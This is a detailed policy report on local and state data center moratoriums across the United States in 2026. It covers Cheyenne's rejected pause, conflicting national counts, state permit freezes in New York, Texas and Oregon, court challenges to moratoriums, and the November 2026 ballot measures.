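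In May 2026, Cheyenne City Councilman Mark Moody proposed a 12-month pause on new data centers. It would have exempted existing data centers and those under construction, according to KGAB's *Should The Cheyenne City Council Approve a Data Center Moratorium?*. City staff would have studied the effects of data centers on the environment, electricity rates, the grid, water and public welfare.

The Cheyenne City Council rejected the pause on May 26 after hours of testimony, with only Moody in favor. Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026) gives the vote as 8–1, while Meadows's *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium* (2026) gives it as 9–1. KGAB's *Cheyenne City Council Votes Against Data Center Moratorium* reports a voice vote, which may explain the difference.

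Some councilors said the city already had answers to the questions staff would study. Others apparently thought the city lacked the staff to study them, according to a petition organizer quoted by KGAB.

WyoFile reported one speaker's warning that developers would go somewhere local opinion mattered less and that residents would lose jobs that let them stay near their families. An accountant who had spent much of his career trying to bring technology jobs to Wyoming made a similar argument in Cowboy State Daily's *An Opportunity Postponed Is An Opportunity Lost* (2026).

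Wyoming produces much more energy than it uses, and Bryan Ayres, the mayor of Mountain View, told Utah Public Radio he would rather see that energy used in the state than exported. His town is near the proposed Prometheus data center, whose developer says it will supply its own power and leave the area's water alone. Ayres opposed excessive tax breaks but welcomed the jobs.

The tax argument for data centers is also stronger in Wyoming than in Mason County. Wyoming exempts data centers from sales tax, but Hiatt lists no property tax break there, so local governments and schools can presumably tax billions of dollars of equipment. The jobs argument is weaker than the tax argument, as it is elsewhere.

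The warning that delay drives developers away is harder to support, at least in Cheyenne. In April, residents objected to a plan to annex 1,260 acres of ranchland for a data center. Their complaints included traffic, water, electricity demand and light pollution, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Angry Cheyenne Residents Speak Out Against Annexation And Proposed Data Center* (2026). The council postponed the decision for five months.

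The developers, Skybox and ViaWest, returned with a written pledge about how they would run the site and promised to protect a stream of treated city water that crosses the ranch. That promise won over Councilman Pete Laybourn, who had opposed the annexation. The council approved it 8–2 on September 28, along with a rezoning.

Wolfe, who had not supported the moratorium in May, joined Moody in voting against the annexation. He said data centers are "lousy neighbors" and that the pledge mostly covered things the developers had planned to do anyway. He wanted a negotiated agreement worth $50 million. Councilman Tom Segrave replied that this was the first data center developer to offer the city such a pledge, that landowners have rights too, and that Wolfe had proposed no ordinances in ten months on the council.

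The council had already approved a 3,500-acre annexation for Microsoft in June and rejected a $50 million community benefits deal for that site. Opponents tried to force a public vote on the annexation but fell about 900 signatures short of the 2,700 they needed, as Davis reported in *Petition challenging Cheyenne’s Microsoft data center fails* (2026).

Cheyenne is writing data center rules without a moratorium, so developers can keep applying in the meantime. In early November, its planning commission sent the council a proposal covering noise, water and power generation, according to KING FM's *Cheyenne's proposed data center regulations aim to manage noise levels*.

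Governor Mark Gordon took a similar approach for the state. His June 3 executive order welcomes data centers and encourages them to pay for the power demand they add, hire Wyoming residents, protect water and wildlife, and be open about their plans. It gave state agencies 60 days to recommend policy changes but made none itself. John Burrows of the Wyoming Outdoor Council called it a good first step and hoped the framework would have "some teeth".

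### Montana, Nevada and New Mexico

Commissioners in Butte-Silver Bow, Montana, voted in early September to pursue a temporary moratorium on data centers (Thompson, 2026, *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*). The vote started the process but did not itself stop applications.

In Nevada, Reno's council adopted a 30-day pause in May and replaced it on June 1 with one that can run until August 31, 2027. Every new data center in Reno needs a conditional use permit, so the city stopped taking those applications, according to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*. The pause ends early if the city adopts adequate rules.

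No county in Nevada or New Mexico appears to have adopted a pause, but New Mexico state regulators rejected a gas pipeline for a large data center project.

### Why some places paused and others didn't

Water was a concern almost everywhere, including Cheyenne, so it doesn't explain why Cheyenne refused to pause. State pressure doesn't explain it either, because the governors of Utah and Wyoming issued similar orders within a week of each other, both favorable to responsible development, and eight Utah governments still paused.

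The debate often began over an active project. The Stratos project led to pauses in two counties, and disputes over particular sites preceded the pauses in Iron County, Bannock County and Salt Lake City. But Grand County paused with no application pending, and Cheyenne had more projects than any of these places.

How much development a pause would delay better explains why some governments supported one and others refused. Box Elder exempted Stratos, Iron County let Antelope proceed, Denver's proposal spared CoreSite's first phase, and Bannock had no authority over the Hoku site. Officials in these places could respond to angry residents without canceling the projects they opposed. In Cheyenne, a pause could have delayed nine data centers in development, and the industry already accounted for a large part of the city's economic growth.

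Election results also varied. Two Box Elder commissioners lost their primaries after approving Stratos. In southeastern Wyoming, many candidates who took a hard line against data centers lost to more moderate ones in August, as Bleizeffer reported in *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?* (2026).

In August, Snell & Wilmer assured developers that Utah's pauses were meant to update local standards, not to prevent development. That was true of Iron County, whose new rules allow projects of any size, but Box Elder's pause ended in a ban on everything a hyperscale developer would want to build.

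No local government in the region appears to have cited the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill as a reason for its decision. Denver's mayor acted before the bill existed, and Sanders later cited Denver's pause in support of a national one. Utah's county officials talked about Stratos, water and gaps in their own codes. Deseret News mentioned the bill only as background in a May article on the Stratos dispute, saying it "hasn't gained traction".

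## How moratoriums spread across the country and met challenges in court

Nobody keeps an official count of data center moratoriums, and unofficial counts differ widely. In the week Sanders announced his bill, he said more than 100 communities had moratoriums, while Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies, counted 54. By October 2026, the total had reached almost 500, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

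Developers sued over the moratoriums. Judges ruled for them in North Carolina and California, and a Texas county repealed its pause before a judge ruled. Meanwhile, New York, Texas and Oregon stopped issuing some of the state permits that data centers need.

### Why the counts differ

The largest figure, 632, comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and markets the results to developers. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counts every city and county where, since January, officials had adopted a moratorium, formally proposed one or ordered a study. Only 270 of these places had adopted a moratorium, and another 25 had extended one. The numbers for each stage add up to 647, so the groups seem to overlap a little. GatherGov used an AI model to sort the discussions, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

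The National League of Cities, an association of city governments, found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*.

Some trackers include moratoriums that have ended. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reports that a tracker from the firm Interconnected Capital had 78 entries in about May 2026, up from eight a year earlier. Fifty were active moratoriums, four were permanent bans, and the rest included proposals and expired moratoriums. The article's headline, however, gives a total of 69. Deseret News apparently used the same tracker when it cited 69 active moratoriums in April.

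The totals also depend on the starting date. *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* (The Information) and *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) both gave totals above 300 in June. Chang's total went back to 2023 and included permanent bans, although local governments had adopted the vast majority of the measures in 2026. GatherGov's figures begin in January 2026, so they would leave out a pause like Kootenai County's, which began and ended in 2025.

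People tracking data center moratoriums also have to decide which pauses to count. Bommarito's collection includes pauses on energy projects, and some resolutions, like the one in Logan County, Colorado, cover both energy projects and data centers. The pause in Chatham County, North Carolina, blocked a data center meant for cryptocurrency mining, so a tracker limited to AI might omit that pause.

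The lowest national counts of local moratoriums are clearly incomplete. A Bipartisan Policy Center report identified 54 on July 29, according to S&P Global, one day after Brookings put the number at 100 or more. But Georgia, Michigan and North Carolina together had more than 70. Georgia Tech researchers had found almost 40 in Georgia, Route Fifty reported. About 20 Michigan communities had paused data centers by May, according to News From The States, and North Carolina had at least 17 local moratoriums by June.

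| Date (2026) | Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Good Jobs First | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| March | Sanders | More than 100 | Local moratoriums |
| About May | Interconnected Capital, in Tom's Hardware | 50 active, 78 listed | The longer list adds bans, proposals and expired moratoriums |
| June | Chang | More than 300 | Moratoriums and bans since 2023 |
| Mid-2026 | National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | At least 76 | Moratoriums and bans, including failed attempts |
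| July 28 | Brookings | At least 100 | Approved local moratoriums |
| July 29 | Bipartisan Policy Center, in S&P Global | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| September 10 | Adhikari | 295 | Moratoriums adopted or extended since January |
| September 10 | Adhikari | 632 | The 295, plus formal proposals and studies |
| October 7 | KGTV | Nearly 500 | Moratoriums and bans |

As of early December, about 500 local governments have probably adopted a moratorium or a ban at some point. That estimate is close to KGTV's October figure, and it fits a total that passed 300 in June and was still growing quickly. A cautious minimum is 300. The number in force is somewhat lower because some pauses have ended, but most began in 2026 and the most common length is a year.

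Sanders's figure of more than 100 looks plausible, since the total passed 300 only three months later. But the United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 500 is little more than 1 percent of them.

### Georgia, North Carolina and Florida

As of September, 45 local governments in Georgia had adopted, proposed or begun studying a moratorium, the most of any state, according to Adhikari. Local governments there started early, in 2025. In May 2026, Camden County became the first on the Georgia coast to adopt a moratorium.

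Several Georgia governments have extended their moratoriums. DeKalb County's 2025 moratorium, originally 100 days, now runs through March 2027, and the county wants to review a study before lifting it. Clayton County extended its moratorium through December 2026, and Augusta extended one by at least 90 days.

North Carolina came second with 39. Chatham County adopted a pause in February, and Orange County, home to Chapel Hill, followed in April. In June, Charlotte's city council voted unanimously for a 150-day moratorium because of worries about rising electricity and water prices. The moratorium doesn't affect existing projects.

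In late October, local leaders and activists called for a statewide data center moratorium at a press conference in Chatham County, North Carolina. The organizers said this made Chatham the sixth county to do so, according to *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Taylor, 2026).

Within months, Florida went from almost no discussion to 37 local governments in a formal process. Many of them are next to each other. Gilchrist County's commissioners pointed to a permanent ban in nearby Jackson County and told their attorney to explore something similar. Santa Rosa County discussed the ban in neighboring Escambia County. Wakulla County officials considered Jackson's approach but worried about being sued under state law.

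Adhikari found that officials or residents in 88 of 1,030 cities and counties had directly cited another place's moratorium. Some cited distant places, such as residents of Clinton, Iowa, who cited Denver's moratorium, and people in Ottawa, Kansas, who cited New York's. Copying a moratorium is easy because another government has already written the ordinance. But neighboring counties hear from the same developers and read the same news, so some would probably have acted anyway.

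Ipsos polls found that opposition to a nearby data center rose at the same time, from about half of Americans in late 2025 to roughly 70 percent within months. By August, most states had at least one local pause, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Officials rarely voted a moratorium down. Adhikari counted nine outright rejections in 2026, including in Cheyenne, Little Rock and Tallahassee. The count excludes proposals that never reached a vote, so it doesn't show that almost all proposed moratoriums passed.

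### Maine's veto

State legislators considered moratoriums too. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research group in New York, listed bills in 14 states as of June 8. Virginia's bill would have covered data centers above 1 MW, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW. Four others set no minimum size.

Some of the bills resembled the one from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. South Carolina's had no fixed end date and would have stopped local approvals until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework". Pennsylvania's would have paused large data centers for three years and let municipalities prohibit them, a power local governments there lack.

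Only Maine and New York had passed a bill by June 8. Maine's, LD 307, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Brookings notes that the project had strong community support.

A single project therefore cost Maine its moratorium. Many local governments have avoided this problem by exempting projects already under way, as Charlotte did.

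### New York's bill and the governor's order

On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 20 MW. An earlier version would have lasted three years. The bill also called for a separate class of electric service for large data centers, energy efficiency goals, and benefits for host communities.

The bill required a state report on data centers' electricity and water use, with recommendations for new rules. The report would have come out no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, at least six months after the pause ended.

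Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62 instead, which began the first statewide moratorium in the country. The order and the bill differ in three main ways:

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Above 20 MW | 50 MW or more |
| What stops | Siting, construction and the start of operations | Discretionary state environmental permits |
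| Study | Due at least 18 months after enactment | During the one-year pause |

The Rockefeller Institute describes five recent proposals in New York, ranging from 180 MW in Albany to 635 MW near Massena, all of which would exceed either limit. The type of permit matters more than the higher threshold, because a developer that already has its environmental permits, or doesn't need a discretionary one, can presumably keep building under the order. The bill would have required it to stop.

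During the year, the state's Department of Public Service is to study the effects of data centers on energy demand, water and air quality. It will also oversee a framework for local negotiations over matters such as infrastructure, child care, wages and local hiring. WilmerHale suggests that Hochul may have been unsure whether the concerns were well founded or which kind of regulation would work best.

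Some New York towns haven't waited for the state. In May, before either measure, more than 350 residents came to a meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, to oppose a 300 MW project. The town board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium.

### Texas and Oregon

Texas matters more to the industry than New York does. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) forecast that Texas will account for almost 30 percent of the data center capacity added nationwide in 2028. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction.

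In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the state's electric grid and paused new connections in the meantime. On September 21, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop approving permits for data centers. In *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, Cobler (2026) called this the latest of several efforts by Abbott to slow development before the November election.

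The agency had trouble carrying out the order. In October, Public Citizen said permits were still going through, which the agency denied (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The agency then suspended some permits and shut down its automated filing system, so developers had to apply on paper.

After Abbott lost the election, his office told the agency on November 13 that the grid operator had finished gathering information on community effects, and the agency resumed permit reviews. The pause had lasted less than eight weeks, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The grid operator had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but didn't plan to report its full findings until December 10. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to pause approvals until legislators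 pass new laws, so the pause could return in 2027.

Oregon's restrictions will last longer. The state had already stopped allowing data centers on state land, and on October 9 it froze air and water-discharge permits for them through July 1, 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues.

None of these three state measures stops all construction, as the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would. They only withhold certain permits.

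### Hill County, Texas: the power to adopt a pause

Hill County was the first in Texas to adopt a data center moratorium. A developer, RCM Hill, LLC, sued in federal court for $100 million. It argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers", since Texas counties generally have no zoning authority.

The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a development checklist. Having gotten rid of the moratorium, the company later dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, a thousandth of what it had asked for.

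No judge decided whether the county had the power to act. A state senator has asked the Texas attorney general for an opinion on whether counties can restrict data centers at all. Hood County commissioners, who had declined to adopt a pause, discussed banning air-cooled data centers to reduce noise, according to Adhikari.

In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers outright, when its council voted 4–3 to exclude them from every zoning district. Developers had proposed at least two just outside the city, in unincorporated Hays County, but none inside it. The ban doesn't apply to those projects, and the county's power to stop them is uncertain. Texas legislators responded to the ban by moving to limit city bans in industrial zones.

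### Chatham County, North Carolina: a developer with a vested right

Chatham County adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026, after ECO TIP West LLC had proposed a 750 MW data center. The company sued, saying it had spent more than $11 million on the project after the county gave it a zoning permit confirming that a data center was allowed there by right. It argued that this gave it a vested right under state law, and complained that county officials had planned the moratorium in "closed-door" discussions.

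By mid-September, a state judge had agreed to exempt the company, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The county can presumably still turn away developers that had no permit before February, but the moratorium no longer stops the project that led to it.

At the end of September, commissioners in Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem, rejected a proposed moratorium after the county attorney warned of legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026). The Chatham ruling may have made that warning more persuasive.

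### Imperial County, California: proof of an emergency

California lets local governments adopt an urgency moratorium for 45 days without the usual process, then extend it to a total of about two years. To do so, they must show a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare.

Imperial County, on the Mexican border, used this procedure after protests against what would be the largest data center in the state. The developer sued and argued that public opposition isn't an emergency. At a hearing on July 28, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was trying to prevent. In September the court ruled that the county had not provided enough evidence of an immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

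State environmental law helped the project's opponents more than the moratorium did. That same month, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the county's approval of the project and ordered an environmental review, so the developer still couldn't build. He found that county officials had illegally shielded the complex, which would cover almost a million square feet, from review under state law, according to *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026).

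The emergency ruling could make similar moratoriums harder for other California governments to defend. Escondido adopted a 45-day urgency moratorium while stressing that nobody had applied to build a data center there. The lack of a project makes an immediate threat hard to prove, but it also means no developer has much reason to sue. Kootenai County, Idaho, based its emergency pause on general figures about data centers, and the pause ended without a known court challenge.

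### What the lawsuits have settled

| Place | Legal question | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Can a county without zoning power adopt a moratorium? | No ruling. The county repealed the moratorium, and the developer dropped its suit for $100,000 in fees |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | Did the developer gain a vested right before the moratorium? | A state judge exempted the developer |
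| Imperial County, California | Did the county prove an immediate threat? | The court ruled that it had not |

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the company can refile it.

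A lawsuit can end a moratorium even without a ruling. Officials in Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned their moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued. A small government may decide that even a strong case isn't worth the legal bills.

Local governments may still be able to pause data centers despite these outcomes. Hill County probably lacked the power, Chatham had already issued a permit, and Imperial used an emergency procedure without enough evidence of an emergency. A county has a much stronger legal case if state law clearly allows moratoriums and the county follows the ordinary procedure before any developer has a vested right. WilmerHale expects developers to try other arguments too, including equal protection, federal preemption and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

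### How much construction moratoriums delay

Brookings argues that moratoriums may quiet residents for a while but won't slow projects already being built. Estimates from SemiAnalysis support this. In September, the firm estimated that about 20,000 MW of data centers were planned in places with local restrictions, but that only 1,500 MW faced delay. By October, its estimate was 2,300 MW out of 21,000, or about 11 percent, all from three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38,000 MW to open across the country in 2027.

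Most of the other projects had legal protection or wouldn't need the paused approval until after the moratorium ended. The October estimate left out the Texas permit pause, which Barkin and colleagues considered the biggest risk to their construction forecast.

These figures don't include developers who avoided a place because of its moratorium, or who never proposed anything. Such cases probably do little to reduce national construction if the developers build elsewhere.

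### Whether a pause leads to oversight

Brookings' broader objection is that a pause alone does not provide oversight. It argues that officials must use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more, and bring residents and developers into the discussion. It opposes permanent bans and wants reporting requirements and protection for electricity customers.

Officials who support moratoriums usually say they want time for this kind of work. In Montgomery County, Maryland, Councilmember Evan Glass said the county needed answers about the Potomac River, electricity rates and nearby communities before it wrote permanent rules. The Urban Institute, a Washington research group, offers officials a checklist in *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments are increasingly acting before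 anyone proposes a project, which gives them more time to write rules.

What governments did after their pauses is a better test than what they said beforehand. It is too early to judge most of them. As of September 10, Adhikari had found only five moratoriums that officials had repealed and three that had expired, compared with 25 that they had extended. But enough is known about some places to compare:

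| Place | What followed the moratorium |
|---|---|
| Social Circle, Georgia | Adopted data center rules and let the moratorium lapse |
| Mason, Michigan | Created a zoning district for technology projects in less than five weeks |
| Groton, Connecticut | Banned data centers above 12,500 square feet |
| Monterey Park, California | Voters banned all data centers in June 2026 |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | Extended the moratorium several times |
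| Lexington, Kentucky | Drafted stricter rules, then extended the moratorium to October 2027 |
| Hill County, Texas | Repealed it after a lawsuit and adopted a checklist |

In the Mountain West, all four counties described earlier whose pauses have ended (Kootenai, Logan, Iron and Box Elder) adopted new rules. In documented cases, new rules usually follow when a pause runs its course without a successful lawsuit. They may follow less often overall, because a government that let its moratorium expire and did nothing would get much less attention.

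Monterey Park's ban passed with 88 percent of the vote, and only another public vote can undo it. The city council chose a ballot measure partly because it would be harder to challenge in court than an ordinance. The ban was a success for residents who never wanted a data center, but it doesn't produce the public information that Brookings wants, because a city that bans data centers has no need to monitor them.

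Adhikari suggests that places facing an actual project tend to choose bans, while those acting early tend to choose pauses and studies. Monterey Park fits this pattern, since its ban grew out of a fight over one proposed site. San Marcos doesn't, and neither does Larimer County, Colorado, which drafted a ban on large data centers although it had received no applications.

Texas is the clearest example of a pause with little oversight. The state resumed environmental permitting before the grid operator published its findings, and Public Citizen complained that officials hadn't explained how they would use the findings. A researcher at FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps the effects of energy projects, called the episode "political theatre".

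Local governments can also regulate data centers without a moratorium. The National League of Cities found at least 28 that had passed data center ordinances, including zoning changes, and four that had signed comprehensive development agreements. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one project, along with targets for hiring, wages and transparency. Unlike an ordinance, which applies to all later developers, an agreement like this covers only one.

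Some pauses are also much longer than a local government needs to write an ordinance. In Michigan, Huron County adopted a three-year moratorium in May 2026, although Mason needed only five weeks. Huron may be waiting for the state to act.

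## The November 2026 ballot measures and where the bill stands

Voters in Monterey Park banned data centers in June, in one of the first U.S. ballot measures on the question. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 more local measures, and the side favoring restrictions won 40. Democrats won both chambers of Congress the same day, but the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill appears to have had no hearing or vote, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

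### What the measures do

The election website Ballotpedia published its count three days after the vote. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the measures by type:

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, in some cases only on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
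| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
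| Rezoning of residential land for industry | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Failed |
| Data centers as an approved use on one site | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Closer review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

The nine advisory questions have no legal force. The other 32 were apparently binding, but some changed little. In Wilmington, Boulder City and Ashville, voters rejected particular sites or terms, and a developer could return with a different proposal. Adams County will now have zoning in its unincorporated areas, which will require data centers there to be on suitably zoned land but doesn't ban them.

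Only 20 of the 40 wins banned or paused data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results by reporting that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

Grove City's measure requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A data center will usually reach the power limit before the water limit, because at the average rate of water use that large technology companies reported for 2024, it would need to draw more than 140 MW to use that much water. Janesville's measure requires voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Both measures show how a community could give the approval that the federal bill would require.

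Many of the votes were lopsided. The group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments against hyperscale data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Its co-founder Jessica Baker said Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton were among the places where the measure won about 70 percent or more, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Mahoney reported the day after the election that, across all the measures, 77 percent of voters voted for restrictions.

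The side favoring restrictions had also won all six local measures decided earlier in 2026. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on tax increment financing districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). These districts use the growth in property taxes from a development to pay for its infrastructure. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were due to decide on bonds for two data center projects in December, and voters in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

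### Why Harwood voted no

Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure was about how the city reviews large projects of any kind, though several headlines described the result as a vote for data centers. The proposed charter amendment would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing, more public information, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). It set no limit on size. Logan County, Colorado, adopted similar rules so it could consider a data center.

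The amendment grew out of anger over Polaris Forge 2, a 280 MW project by the Texas company Applied Digital. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements in July 2025, and that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, worried about noise because an elementary school is about a mile away. He and other residents formed Voices of Harwood and drafted the amendment. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that its town halls and other meetings go well beyond what the law requires.

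Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment because it could have affected other businesses and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size". The regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers against it. Swartz also complained that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no himself if he had known only the summary (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

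The amendment wouldn't have affected the data center, which was already under construction, so voters were weighing the cost of reviewing future projects. That is a much less emotional question than whether to allow a data center next door. Matt Gardner, director of the North Dakota League of Cities, saw the vote as an example of local decision-making.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The 41 measures are not a random sample of American opinion. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, while Idaho, Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and Kentucky had none. Four of the 40 wins came from the same voters in Wilmington on the same day.

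Mahoney reported that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Residents usually gather signatures where a project has angered people and they think they can win. People who would welcome a data center have less reason to start a petition, since their county commissioners can approve the project without one.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) groups measures by what a yes vote would do, to check whether the results reflect how often unsure voters vote no. By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved 27 of the 28 measures that would restrict or oppose data centers and rejected all 13 that would allow or support them. Unsure voters might explain some of the rejections, but they can't explain the 27 approvals, because a no vote in those places would have left the rules as they were.

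The results are good evidence that opponents can win a local vote almost anywhere they manage to get one. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of places that had no measure. None of the types of measure that Bonatesta lists concerned a national halt.

### What polls add

Polls include people in places without a data center dispute. In September 2025, only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the other 56 percent may have been undecided or willing to accept one. Opposition later reached roughly 70 percent in the Ipsos polls cited above.

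That is not far below the 77 percent of November voters who chose restrictions. The places that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole, but perhaps not by much. The comparison is rough because someone who opposes a nearby data center might still vote against a ban, and someone who wants stricter rules might accept a data center that follows them.

After the election, Sanders posted that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium and that Democrats "must deliver", Newsweek reported. Free Press Action also uses the election results to argue for a federal moratorium in its petition to the incoming Congress. But people who oppose a nearby data center may not support stopping construction everywhere. Leslie Duncan of Kootenai County, Idaho, for example, would probably support local pauses in a poll but oppose a national one.

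Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. In August, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium that would end only for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not necessarily ready to halt construction nationally. He called a national moratorium a "blunt and economically costly response".

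### What the winning candidates promised

*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) examined the public positions of 393 congressional winners and 34 winning candidates for governor, using preliminary results. Most of these winners want some regulation of data centers, but far fewer want to stop construction.

| Position | Congressional winners | Winning governors |
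|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium at some level | 61 | 12 |
| Regulation or conditions on development | 246 | 20 |
| Voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act, no broader position documented | 68 | not listed |
| Active support for development, without restrictions | 3 | not listed |
| Unclear | 15 | 2 |

Among congressional winners, 23 percent of Democrats and 3 percent of Republicans supported a ban or moratorium. Among governors, half of the Democrats and 8 percent of the Republicans did. The only Republican governor to support one, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, has proposed a temporary pause in the state's 2027 budget.

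Even the count of 61 candidates overstates support for the federal bill, because it includes some who want only state or local pauses. Fifty-seven of the 61 won House seats. If all 57 voted for a national moratorium, they would provide only about a quarter of the 218 votes needed for a majority of the full House.

It is hard to tell how much data centers contributed to the Democratic victory. A Newsweek analysis cited by Edwards found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose. But Republicans lost seats across the country for many reasons, and their party's president had made rapid construction a priority. Ruddock points out that voters were also worried about grocery and gas prices, corruption, and immigration enforcement. The AI industry's main network of political groups, Leading the Future, spent millions of dollars on races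 from South Carolina to Arizona with little success.

In Texas, some winning candidates may not have the power to keep their promises. James Talarico, who won a U.S. Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which only the state legislature can repeal. The incoming agriculture commissioner, the first Democrat in that office in 40 years, has promised to support communities that fight data centers, but presumably has little say over permits.

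Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has more power. During the campaign she urged Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. She has promised a pause and could try to impose it through the state environmental agency, as Abbott did. Passing new laws will be harder. Democrats won the Texas House, but the state Senate was not among the chambers that changed hands, according to Bonatesta. If the two chambers can't agree, a pause that stays in place until new laws pass could last much longer than Abbott's.

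Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans connected the tax breaks with school closures. In his view, they saw officials claim to have no money for schools and then give billions to data centers.

Other states may act sooner. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, so they can influence how a utility divides the cost of serving data centers. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, also supports a moratorium, so a new version of the bill her predecessor vetoed could become law.

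### The bill in December 2026

By the end of August, neither the U.S. Senate bill nor its House companion had moved beyond referral to committee, and no hearing or vote appears to have followed. The Senate bill has no cosponsors on its public record, and the House bill has 14, all Democrats.

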